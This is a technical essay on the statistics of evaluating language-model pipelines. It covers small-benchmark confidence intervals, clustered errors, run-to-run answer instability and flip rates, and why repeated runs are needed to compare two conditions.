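The 1.96 in a 95% interval comes from the normal curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for averages of many independent values. The approximation fails when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Intervals for paired comparisons and for benchmarks with related questions had similar problems.

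The shortfall is mild at 100 questions, and Wang notes that it matters mainly in the tails. It is much worse at 20 questions. A pipeline that gets all 20 right has an estimated standard error of zero, so the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%. They also supply short programs for Bayesian intervals, including one for paired comparisons.

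If the team had seen the same 4-point rise on only 50 questions, with six marks going up and four going down, McNemar's approximate test would have given p = 0.53 and the exact test p = 0.75. Neither would be evidence of a real change, but the gap between them shows how rough the approximation is with so few questions.

Scores on small test sets also vary by chance, and this variation is easy to mistake for a discovery. GSM-Symbolic gave models 50 versions of its 100-question test and treated the variation in scores as noteworthy. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored between about 69% and 81%. ICLR Blogposts compared this range with the 95% Wilson interval around the model's 74% on the original 100 questions, which is about 65% to 82%. The whole range falls within that interval, so sampling variation could easily account for it.

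### Related questions

If the team wrote five questions about each of 100 documents, it has fewer than 500 independent pieces of evidence about how B would do on other documents. Where B reads one document well, it may do better on all five questions. Miller handles this by adding up the products of deviations for every pair of questions from the same group:

clustered standard error² = ordinary standard error² + (1/N²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

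The sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions i and j that share a group. If answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger than the ordinary one.

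When questions come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). In a comparison of two conditions, ρ is the correlation between the paired differences, which may be lower than the correlation between the raw scores because pairing removes difficulty that both conditions share. If ρ is 0.2 in the team's five-question groups, the factor is √1.8 = 1.34, the standard error rises to 2.7 points, and p rises from 0.046 to about 0.13.

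*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used real results to measure how much scores vary when test problems share a source. Scores on sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template. The standard deviation rose to 9.2 points when each set had ten variants of each of ten templates, and ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true score only about half the time. Coding tasks from the same software repository were much less alike than variants of the same template. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0.

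Clustered standard errors don't fully solve the problem when there are few groups, because the data then contain little information about how groups differ. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results, such as other systems' public scores on the same benchmark, and widening the interval accordingly.

All of this applies to claims about a wider population of questions. For a claim about these 500 questions only, it doesn't matter that some have similar success probabilities, as long as the random variation in each answer is independent of the variation in the others.

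### The best of many conditions

Suppose the team tries ten new settings, none better than A, and reports the highest-scoring one. If the paired standard error is 2.0 points, each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.5 standard deviations above their common true value, so the reported setting will typically look 2.2 points better than it is.

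The simplest correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005 for ten. The 4-point rise, with p = 0.046, would not be significant even if the team had tried only one other setting, because the threshold for two comparisons is 0.025. Testing the winning setting on new questions is a better check. Rerunning it on the same 500 questions removes the luck in individual answers, but not any advantage the setting has because it happens to suit those questions.

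### A disturbance shared by the whole run

The calculation so far assumes that chance affects each answer independently. If something shifts a whole run, the marks move together and adding questions doesn't average the shift away. Suppose each run's true average varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, perhaps because the search service works better on some days. The standard error of the difference between A and B becomes √(2.0² + 1² + 1²), or 2.4 points, and p rises to about 0.10. With 50,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.2 points without these shifts but still 1.4 points with them.

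If the service changes between runs, one run per condition can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of setting B, and pairing doesn't remove the problem. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of AI agents, notes this limitation in its own comparisons, some of which used runs made at least a day apart on a service that might have changed in between.

Some shared disturbances come from the pipeline's design. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) ran small models 30 to 100 times on the same questions and tested whether they got groups of questions right or wrong in the same runs. The test detected no such groups in 12 experiments with independently drawn answers, but it detected them in all three experiments where the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. With a shared seed, a random number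 that favours the answer "B" on one multiple-choice question can favour it on many others. The average may hardly change, because "B" is right for some of those questions and wrong for others. The test could miss a small group of linked questions, but it was good at detecting weak links across many questions when enough of them were borderline.

Many pipelines put today's date in the prompt, which makes it another shared input. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that when only that date changed, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on the multiple-choice test MMLU varied with a standard deviation of 0.78% of the average score. For an average score of 70%, that would be about half a percentage point. Changes in batch size, number format and GPU had somewhat smaller effects.

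Evidence about hosted services is mixed. Zhou and colleagues looked for shifts between five runs of 14 coding models and found none. The largest gap between runs, pooled over models, was 0.8 points with one prompt and 1.4 with another, well within chance. But they had submitted all five runs in one batch job, so they could not have detected a change from one day to the next. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that answers to identical requests sent a day apart agreed 78% of the time, below the preset requirement of 99%. That figure includes ordinary variation between reruns, and answers can change without moving the average, so it is more a reason for caution than a measurement of shared shifts.

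Alternating between A and B guards against a provider's update and also helps with slow days. The team can alternate question by question and still need only one run per condition.

### Thirty runs of each pipeline

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, provide a check on single-run comparisons, as they planned 30 runs of every configuration. They first tested ten reasoning strategies, ranging from a single direct answer to searches over many partial solutions, with one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. They then tested 12 models with one simple prompt. The six tasks included arithmetic puzzles, coding and questions that require several documents, with 50 to 109 questions per task.

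On HotpotQA, the multi-document task, the leading strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the leading model beat its nearest competitor in 88%. Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that a single score can misrank systems without any sign of the error, which is true of a score without an error bar. If the scores are roughly normal, a 77% win rate means that the true gap is about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. With a proper standard error, a single-run study would find such a gap significant perhaps one time in ten. The result would usually be inconclusive, which is appropriate for a gap that small on 100 questions.

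The researchers also tested whether random word choice explains the variation. They ran three strategies on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, then compared the spread of scores at 0 and 0.7 with Levene's test, a standard test for unequal variances. The middle half of the scores was about as widely spread at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely. In two of the nine combinations, every run had the same score, so these provided no evidence either way. The result fits the evidence that hosted models vary at temperature 0, and some strategies add randomness of their own. Better instructions and answer extraction raised average scores without reducing the spread. On the arithmetic puzzles, replacing the model's judgement of partial solutions with an exact check raised the average and reduced the spread.

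Finally, Potatmitis and colleagues split the variance of individual marks into parts:

| Part of the variance | Strategies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat effect | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Residual | 24.8% | 26.7% |

Most of the rest came from differences between tasks, systems and questions. The repeat effect in the first row measures only the shift common to all the questions in a run, so its small size doesn't show that reruns hardly matter. If a system answers question 17 correctly and question 18 incorrectly in one run, and does the reverse in the next, its average stays the same and the repeat effect is zero. This variation is in the residual, which is around 20 to 45 times as large as the repeat effect.

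Even small repeat effects can matter for averages, because averaging over questions shrinks the residual but not a shared shift. If the total variance of a mark is about 0.2, a repeat effect of 1.2% means that run averages vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Some of this variation comes from independent luck on 50 to 109 questions. That luck accounts for roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of the split, assuming the percentages are shares of the sum of squares. The remainder suggests that some runs did shift as a whole, particularly with the more elaborate strategies. For the team's comparison, a shift of just 2 points would be as large as the paired standard error.

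## Why one run cannot show how stable an answer is

Let p_i be the probability that the pipeline answers question i correctly. A single run is enough to put an error bar on the average score because the average of p_i² cancels out of the variance of the marks. But within-question variance, which measures how much the marks on the same question vary between runs, equals the mean of p_i minus the average of p_i². A single run cannot be used to estimate the average of p_i², so it cannot show how stable the answers are.

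### The argument as a proof

Suppose the questions are independent random draws from a wider population, and the pipeline's success probabilities in that population average m. Whatever else is true of those probabilities, the pipeline gets a randomly drawn question right with probability m. The chance of any particular series of N marks, r of them right, is then

m^r × (1 − m)^(N − r)

This formula depends on the success probabilities only through their mean, m. Two pipelines with the same m are equally likely to produce any given set of marks, so no calculation on the marks can tell them apart. Adding questions doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of m more precise.

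The range this leaves open is wide. For any p between 0 and 1, p² is no larger than p, so the average of p_i² is at most m. It is at least m², because a variance can't be negative. Subtracting from m gives

0 ≤ within-question variance ≤ m(1 − m)

The within-question variance is 0 if every question has a success probability of 0 or 1, and m(1 − m) if every question has the same probability m. The flip rate is twice this variance, so it can be anywhere from 0 to 2m(1 − m), or 0 to 38% for setting B, where m = 0.74. The team's one run could not have shown the 23.6% flip rate assumed in the earlier example.

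A single run still cannot show how stable each answer is if the 500 questions are treated as a fixed set. The success probabilities that best fit the marks are 1 for every question the pipeline got right and 0 for every question it got wrong, so any pipeline would look perfectly stable.

Zhou and colleagues note that nobody can estimate the variance components from one run. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) had already shown a more general result for a large set of biased coins, each flipped t times. The outcomes give information only about the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^t, where p is a coin's probability of heads. If each coin is a question and each flip is a run, one run gives only the average of p, and a second adds the average of p², which is all that is needed to estimate within-question variance.

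Their example shows how much the second flip can add. If each coin is flipped twice and about a quarter land heads both times, a quarter tails both times, and a quarter in each mixed order, then about half the coins have changed sides. That is the highest rate possible, and it requires the probability of heads, p, to be 0.5, so nearly all the coins must be close to fair. After one flip each, the same coins would have shown half heads and half tails, as would a set in which half the coins are two-headed and half are two-tailed.

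### Three pipelines that score 70%

Three invented pipelines show what this means in practice. All of them score 70% on average:

| Pipeline | Success probabilities | Flip rate | Right in all of five runs (pass^5) | Right in at least one of five (pass@5) | Right again, if right the first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 70% of questions at 1, 30% at 0 | 0% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Uniform | every question at 0.7 | 42% | 16.8% | 99.8% | 70% |
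| Mixed | 60% at 1, 20% at 0.5, 20% at 0 | 10% | 60.6% | 79.4% | 93% |

In the mixed pipeline, only the 20% of questions with a 0.5 chance of a correct answer can flip. They flip half the time, so the overall flip rate is 10%. The pipeline's pass^5 is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or 60.6%.

For someone who has just received a right answer to question 17, the last column matters most because it gives the probability that another run will also be right. This probability is the average of p² divided by the average of p. It is 100%, 70% or 93%, depending on the case, and the single run is equally consistent with all three.

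Real systems can also differ widely in how stable their answers are. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) ran 739 questions ten times each through a deployed assistant that searches product documentation. They counted a run as a hit if the search found the page that answers the question. The hit rate per run was 61.5%. From that figure alone, the share of questions with a hit in all ten runs could have been anywhere between 0.8% (0.615¹⁰) and 61.5%. The actual share was 50.9%, and 69.4% of questions had a hit in at least one run.

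The search succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 18.5% of the questions. On each of these questions, between 20% and 56% of the pairs of runs must disagree, depending on how the ten results split. The flip rate across all questions is therefore between about 4% and 10%, so the search is fairly close to always succeeding or always failing on a given question. With only one run, the flip rate could have been anything up to 47%.

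*Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025) found the opposite pattern when it tested older chatbots on Japan's licensing examination for dietitians. Bing in its "Precise" mode had the most right answers overall, but it gave the right answer in all ten sessions for only 10% of the questions.

### What one answer says about one question

One correct answer to question 17 gives very little information about p_17, the pipeline's probability of answering it correctly. A success probability of 0.05 would produce that result one time in twenty, so a one-sided 95% bound excludes only values below 0.05. It does not rule out p_17 = 0.1, at which the pipeline would usually fail the question.

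An estimate that starts from a prior belief depends as much on that belief as on the run. If every value of p_17 is equally plausible beforehand, one success raises the chance of success on the next run from 1/2 to 2/3. After the same success, starting from the all-or-nothing pipeline gives 100%, and starting from the uniform pipeline gives 70%.

A single result can be a decent guess on average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of language models as graders, one verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time. But calculating that figure required repeated trials, and a single verdict does not show whether it is one of the 13.4% that differ from the majority.

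### A steady average with unsteady answers

Some teams run a pipeline several times, see that the score barely moves, and conclude that its answers are stable. This doesn't follow. As long as the random variation in each answer is independent of the variation in the others, the fixed-set standard error, squared, is

variance of a run's score = within-question variance / N

Averaging over many questions makes the score steady even if the individual answers are not. With 500 questions, the uniform pipeline's score has a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points from run to run. With 50,000 questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 points, but 42% of the outcomes still change between any two runs.

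The formula also works backwards:

flip rate = 2 × N × (standard deviation of the run scores)²

Bjarnason and colleagues ran one coding agent ten times on 500 tasks, and the standard deviation of its score was 1.5 points. Even this small spread implies a flip rate of 2 × 500 × 0.015², or about 22%, so more than a hundred tasks would change outcome between two typical runs.

This estimate is rough. With ten normally distributed scores, a 95% interval for the variance goes from 0.47 to 3.3 times its estimated value, which would put the flip rate between 11% and 75%. The flip rate cannot exceed 2m(1 − m), where m is the average share of tasks solved. Here m is 34.4%, so the upper end drops to 45%. Even a perfect estimate of the flip rate would not identify which tasks flip.

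Run scores also give a less precise estimate of the flip rate than the marks on individual questions do. Wang notes that the variance they give is right on average but noisier, and the difference is large here. If a team kept the marks from just two runs and found that 22.5% of the 500 marks had changed, its 95% interval for the flip rate would be about 19% to 26%.

The backward calculation depends heavily on independence. If whole runs shift with a standard deviation of 1 point, as in the earlier example, only 1.5² − 1² = 1.25 of the observed 2.25 squared points comes from independent variation, and the implied flip rate drops to 12.5%. A shared random seed can instead make the implied flip rate too low, because the changes it produces partly cancel in the average.

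*CausalOdyssey* (2026) provides a direct example from an experiment meant to measure something else. Its system ranks possible rare diseases for a patient, and several agents then check and explain the result. The researchers removed one later agent at a time and reran everything on 624 patients. These agents can't affect the ranking, so any change in it had to come from rerunning the model that produces it, at temperature 0.3.

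In one comparison, the right disease moved into or out of first place for 57 patients (9%). No score difference exceeded 2.4 points. If the 57 changes were random in direction, they would typically shift the total by about √57 ≈ 7.5 patients, or 1.2 points. A reader who treated the largest difference as a real effect would have concluded that the explanation-writing agent harms the ranking.

### Token probabilities

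The marks from one run do not show how stable each answer is, so a substitute for repeated runs needs another measurement or an assumption. Token probabilities are the best additional measurement, but only for a narrow range of uses. If a multiple-choice prompt makes the model give its answer as the first token, the probability of the correct option is p_i itself. Miller recommends using this probability in place of the mark to remove the random component from the score. The probability also gives the within-question variance. For example, if a single call gives the correct option a probability of 0.7, the question has a 42% chance of changing outcome between two runs.

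The probabilities have to be those at the temperature the pipeline uses. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, it gives them about 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5, and the chance that two runs give different answers falls to 26%. On hosted models the probabilities also fluctuate between identical requests, so *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* treats each reported value as a draw from a distribution. The fluctuation adds some error, but the method is still usable.

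The method fails when the model reasons before it answers, for the same reason that repeating only the last step of a pipeline fails. Suppose the reasoning leads to 1987 in 70% of runs and to another answer in the rest, and the model then assigns nearly all the probability to whichever answer it reached. Any one run will give 1987 a probability near 1 or near 0, so the answer looks almost perfectly stable, even though the chance that two runs give different answers is about 42%.

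Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, similarly note that a token probability under one prompt need not equal a reasoning system's chance of a correct final answer. They add that some providers do not reveal token probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* suggests a more modest use of token probabilities from a single run, to estimate the effect of rounding errors. This is a proposal for future work, and the estimate would not include variation from random word choice.

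### Stated confidence and internal signals

A team could instead ask the model to state its confidence, but this works only if the stated confidence rises and falls with the probability of success on fresh runs. In a pipeline that searches, a model that has retrieved the text of the treaty may correctly report high confidence, but nothing in that run shows that 40% of searches miss the text.

Even without a search step, a model's stated confidence is poor evidence of how stable its answer is. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. They found that stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with the agreement among ten sampled answers. They asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice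 between answering and passing when a wrong answer loses points. The rank correlations between these three measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, so they can't all be tracking the probability of success. Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, so the ratings can do little to distinguish stable answers from unstable ones.

Larger models may do better, but their ratings also depend on the wording of the request. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) asked DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet models to rate the same fixed answers under equivalent prompts. Changing the prompt alone moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of the ratings across a threshold of 0.8. A possible remedy is to train a model to report its own consistency. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried this on a small model, Gemma 3 4B. The preregistered test gave a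 negative result, which was followed by what the paper's title calls a "post-hoc rescue".

Internal signals look more promising. Ghosh and colleagues trained simple classifiers, or *probes*, to predict from the models' internal activations, before any answer was written, which questions would have more disagreement than usual among the ten samples. On average, a probe at the best layer ranked a randomly chosen inconsistent question above a consistent one 88% of the time for factual questions and 79% for mathematical ones. Guessing would give 50%. Picking the best of 21 layers inflates these results somewhat.

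A probe needs open access to the model, and training it still requires repeated runs. The researchers had to sample ten answers to every training question to label it. A probe might extend the results of those runs to new questions of the same kind.

### Agreement among samples inside a run

When a pipeline votes among several answers within a run, their agreement measures only the stability of the steps repeated for each answer, which may be just the last step.

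Gupta and colleagues measured how much that can miss. Taking all pairs of runs on the same question, they had a language model judge whether the two answers were equivalent, and found 8,092 pairs (24%) that were not. They then looked for the first step at which the two runs differed:

| First difference between the two runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Retrieval (number, type or content of searches) | 43.9% |
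| Final text only | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Extra steps in one run | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

In a fifth of the pairs, the runs already differed in how many searches they issued at the start. The first difference may not have caused the different answers, and the shares depend on the thresholds for calling two searches different. Still, resampling only the final text would have reproduced the conditions of less than a fifth of these disagreements.

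When a pipeline consists only of the model call, agreement within a run is a much better guide to how stable an answer is. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined runs of many samples whose majority answer was wrong. For each question, they used the other runs to estimate how often the model gives each wrong answer, then simulated a run of independent draws at those rates. For five open models, with the same procedure in every run, the simulated agreement matched the real agreement almost exactly.

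*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used the work of 53 participants in a graduate course, each with their own prompts. In these data, the simulated agreement for the GPT-4.1 family was only 81% to 93% of the real figure on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, and 59% to 78% on AIME, so samples within a run agreed more than the other runs would have predicted. The two sets of data differ in both models and procedure, so comparing them can't establish the cause, though the different prompts are a plausible one. If the prompts are responsible, agreement within a run is a good guide to reruns under the same condition and a worse guide once something changes.

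The size of the majority is also a clue to how stable an answer is. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) started with 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions, then added 16 more for each of 201 selected questions. The most common answer changed on 33 of the 201, and the margin of the original vote helped identify which ones.

Ding found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA question, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

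### Similar questions

The team also cannot treat similar questions as reruns of each other unless it assumes that they all have the same success probability. Suppose the pipeline correctly answers seven of ten questions about treaty dates. If all ten have the same success probability, it is probably somewhere near 0.7, and each answer is quite unstable. But the pipeline might instead always get those seven right and always get the other three wrong. As with the full set of questions, a single run cannot distinguish these two cases.

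That assumption can fail even when a question changes only slightly. Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 GPQA questions and drew 50 samples for each ordering. The majority answer kept the same content across orderings on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. If reordering the options changes the majority answer this often, a different question about another treaty is unlikely to be a good stand-in.

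Similar questions are more useful for estimating an answer's stability when someone has already run them repeatedly. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports eight runs of a DeepSeek model on the same 44 questions about one research paper. The average similarity between runs, where 1 means identical text, was 0.92 for factual items such as the publication reference, 0.75 for descriptive questions, and 0.66 overall. Knowing a question's type would therefore help in guessing how stable its answer is.

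Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier that saw only the words of each question, and its performance depended on the subject. On factual questions, it ranked those the model answered inconsistently above those it answered consistently 67% to 89% of the time, often matching the probes at the layer where they first became informative. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the figure was only 50% to 63%. The wording of an arithmetic problem is apparently a poor predictor of whether the model will solve it the same way twice.

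### Item-response models

The most elaborate substitute comes from educational testing. *Item response theory* analyses the marks of many test-takers on many questions together, and researchers now apply it with language models as the test-takers. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that model i gets question j right is

1 / (1 + exp(−1.702 × a_j × (θ_i − b_j)))

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With one run from each of 100 models, the analysis yields a probability for every model on every question, which looks very much like p_i.

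Reading it that way requires assuming that equally able models have the same probability of success on any given question. Suppose 100 equally able models try question 17 once each and 70 get it right. The fitted probability is about 0.7, whether each model would succeed on 70% of its runs or 70 models would always succeed and 30 would always fail. The proof at the start of this section applies again, with models in place of questions.

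Takayama and Shimizu's version adds information about single models by combining marks with token probabilities. It assumes that the two have the same expected value for a given model and question. Takayama and Shimizu make this assumption in their simulations too, and they state that the simulations do not show it holds for any actual benchmark. They also note that rerunning one model reduces the noise in its results, while adding another model gives new information about the questions.

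Wang argues that anyone who models question difficulty should first deal with the noise from rerunning, and cites earlier work in which item-response models performed poorly on language-model evaluations. It is safer to read a fitted probability of 0.7 for question 17 as the success rate of comparable models on that question than as the chance that this pipeline will get it right again.

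## Changed answers between two conditions

Studies that compare two conditions often list the questions whose outcome changed. In the running example, going from three passages to ten changed 60 answers from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. With one run per condition, some or nearly all of these 100 changes could have come just from running the pipeline a second time, so they don't show that 60 questions need more evidence or that extra passages cause errors on the other 40.

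### Two pipelines behind the same list

If the pipeline is deterministic, rerunning either setting would give the same marks. Every success probability is then 0 or 1, and the difference between the settings caused all 100 changes, including the 40 answers that went from right to wrong.

Now suppose that the pipeline is random and that reading ten passages raises every question's success probability by 4 points. Under A, 350 questions have a success probability of 0.909 and 150 have 0.212. Under B, the probabilities are 0.949 and 0.252. The averages are still 70% and 74%, and the expected numbers of changes are

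fixed = 350 × 0.091 × 0.949 + 150 × 0.788 × 0.252 = 60

broken = 350 × 0.909 × 0.051 + 150 × 0.212 × 0.748 = 40

The counts are the same, but B has not made a single question harder.

| | Deterministic pipeline | Random pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Within-question variance under A | 0 | 0.108 |
| Outcomes that change from A to B | 100 | 100 |
| Outcomes that change between two runs of A | 0 | 108 |
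| Outcomes that change between two runs of B | 0 | 90 |
| Questions less likely to be right under B | 40 | 0 |
| "Broken" questions that come right on a fresh run of B | 0% | 53% |

In the random pipeline, rerunning A changes more outcomes than switching to B does. The 60–40 imbalance is still evidence that the average rose, but one run per condition can't show which pipeline produced the list or how stable an answer is.

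### Subtracting the disagreement between repeats

A second run of each condition makes it possible to separate the two explanations. Take a question with success probability p under A and q under B. The chance that a run of A and a run of B give different outcomes is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Two runs of A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of B with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of those two is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), so subtracting it leaves only the last term:

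excess disagreement = disagreement between conditions − average disagreement between repeats = average of (p − q)²

For the deterministic pipeline, this is 20% − 0% = 20%. For the random pipeline, it is 20% − 19.84% = 0.16%, which is the square of the 4-point shift.

Excess disagreement is based on squared shifts, so it doesn't equal the share of questions that changed. An excess of 10% could mean that 10% of the questions went from always wrong to always right, or that the chance of a correct answer moved by 50 percentage points on 40% of them. Small shifts add little to the measure even if they affect every question, so it can supplement the change in the average but not replace it.

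### A search index that grew

Ning and Li apply this subtraction to answers instead of marks, in a method they call the Snapshot Compatibility Audit. It collects two answers to each question from the old version of a system and two from the new one. For question i, w_i is the average agreement between answers from the same version, and c_i is the average agreement over the four pairs that take one answer from each version. The excess is

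D = average over questions of (w_i − c_i)

Agreement is 1 minus disagreement, so this is the same calculation as before. Asked to name Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the system answered "The Devastator" twice before the update and "The Executor" twice after it. This gives w_i = 1 and c_i = 0, so the question contributes 1. If both versions had given each answer once, w_i would be 0, c_i would be 0.5, and the contribution would be −0.5. Because a single question's contribution is very noisy, the method relies on the average across questions.

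Their main study used 400 questions from Natural Questions, a public benchmark. The system searched a fixed collection of web text and passed the top eight documents to a DeepSeek model. The researchers expanded the search from one of the index's seven partitions (shards) to all seven and kept everything else the same. A language model then judged which answers had the same meaning. It was not shown the reference answer or which index each answer came from.

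| What counts as the same answer | Disagreement, one shard against seven | Disagreement between repeats | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 21.1% | 10.9% | 10.25 points |
| Same text after tidying | 81.2% | 74.8% | 6.4 points |

A study with one answer per version would have attributed all of the 21.1% to the larger index, when about half of it was ordinary variation. The remaining excess is well above zero, with a 95% interval of 7.2 to 13.4 points. Yet accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Among 800 comparisons between an old answer and a new one, 46 went from matching the reference answer to not matching it and 34 went the other way. Another 155 went from one unmatched answer to a different unmatched answer, which can't affect accuracy at all. (These three counts include ordinary variation, because the subtraction applies only to the overall rate.)

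The pattern held in two smaller studies, although the size of the excess varied. On 200 questions from another benchmark, the excess was 2.1 points, while accuracy rose by 1.25 points. With a second DeepSeek model on 100 of the original questions, the excess was 8.75 points, while accuracy rose by 3 points.

Ning and Li also looked for individual questions whose answers had changed, and found 40 "stable flips", where both old answers agreed, both new answers agreed, and the old and new answers differed. A question with two equally likely answers before and after the update would show this pattern by chance one time in eight. For any unchanged question, the chance of a false flip is at most a quarter of the chance that two repeats disagree. Repeats disagreed 10.9% of the time, so chance would produce at most about 11 false flips in 400 questions on average, and most of the 40 are probably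 real.

However, two calls are too few to show that an answer is stable. An answer that the system gives 70% of the time will appear in both calls about half the time. The researchers also chose this definition of "stable" after completing the main analysis, so the count of 40 describes these data and doesn't test a prediction.

The repeats in this study reused the retrieved documents, which was reasonable because a second search had returned exactly the same documents for every question. In a pipeline whose search varies, reusing the documents would make that variation look like an effect of the update.

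### Comparisons in which nothing relevant changed

The reruns of *CausalOdyssey*, the rare-disease system, were an accidental control. Each one left out an agent that acts only after the ranking is complete, so the ranking score should not have changed. These are the actual changes for the same 624 patients, with the system choosing among either 10 or 30 candidate diseases:

| Agent removed | Change in score, 10 candidates | Change in score, 30 candidates |
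|---|---|---|
| Verifier, which checks the top diagnosis | −1.28 points | −1.76 points |
| Narrator, which writes the explanation | +2.40 points | +0.80 points |
| Interrogator, which proposes a further test | +0.80 points | +0.16 points |

The drop of 1.76 points is a net loss of 11 patients. Since 57 patients changed outcome in this comparison, the right disease must have dropped out of first place for 34 and moved into it for 23. Someone who didn't know the order of the steps could have presented the 34 as patients whom the Verifier had rescued, and would probably have found a plausible medical explanation for some of them.

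Adding the language model's ranking to a deterministic search moved the right disease into first place for 176 of 1,122 patients and out of first place for 35. The changes in the rerun were much more evenly split, at 34 against 23, so variation between runs is not a credible explanation for the system's main result.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines claims that models improve by training on their own output. Work in this area counts the problems a model has "learned" and those it has "corrupted". As a control, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature 0, with no training in between. When they compared one answer per problem from each run, the model appeared to have learned 6 problems and corrupted 9. When they instead estimated each success rate from 128 samples, they found one corrupted problem and none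 learned.

Controlling for run-to-run variation requires repeated runs of both conditions. In *Escalate on Failure*, Hudes (2026) tested a coding model that switches to a slower reasoning mode after four failed attempts. Of 225 exercises, this schedule solved 15 that the baseline of ten fast attempts had failed, and failed 4 that the baseline had solved. An identical rerun of the schedule differed from the first on 9 exercises, gaining 4 and losing 5. If the baseline varied equally, the excess over run-to-run variation would be 19 − 9 = 10 exercises. But Hudes ran the baseline only once, so its variation is unknown. The report's other schedules all beat the baseline too, which is encouraging, but these comparisons are not independent because an unlucky baseline run would have made every schedule look better.

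The estimate of repeat disagreement can also be too noisy to use. *Exact on Paper* (2026) describes an automatic check that rejects a change to the software serving a model if the change causes too many flips beyond those between unchanged copies. The check caught two configurations that store numbers in 8 bits and had passed a test of average accuracy. But when the researchers restarted the same unchanged server three times, pairs of restarts differed on 25 to 62 items. With the pair that differed least as the standard, the check rejected the third restart, although nothing had changed. The researchers recommend using at least three unchanged copies.

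### Questions that only one system solves

Lists of changed answers are also used to argue for combining systems. At least one of A and B got 410 of the 500 questions right, so a perfect way of choosing between them would score 82%, compared with 74% for B alone. For the deterministic pipeline, choosing between A and B could therefore improve accuracy. For the random pipeline, two runs of B would get at least one right answer on about 415 questions, so adding A is no better than running B again. A router that picks a setting before seeing the answers could not beat B for this pipeline, because B is the better choice for every question.

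*Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports repeated runs of agents that operate websites. In two runs of the same condition, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, the tasks that one run solved and the other failed made up between 4.9% and 7.6% of all tasks. A gain from combining two different agents therefore has to exceed the gain from combining two runs of one agent before it can be attributed to the difference between the agents.

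### Retrying the failures

A team trying to improve setting A might save money by testing a change only on the 150 questions that A got wrong. Suppose it retries them with ten passages and gets 60 right, a recovery rate of 40%. With the random pipeline, rerunning A unchanged on the same questions would have gotten about 54 right.

This is *regression to the mean*. A set of failures from one run includes questions that the pipeline usually gets right and happened to miss. On a fresh run, many of these return to normal without any improvement in the pipeline. The expected recovery rate is

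recovery rate with no change = within-question variance / failure rate = 0.108 / 0.30 = 36%

If the team also reran A's 350 successes, the same number of questions (54) would go from right to wrong, but a study that retries only failures doesn't measure these changes. Adding the 60 recovered questions to the original 350 gives 82%, which is the success rate with up to two attempts per question when someone can recognize a right answer. It shouldn't be compared with A's single-run score of 70%.

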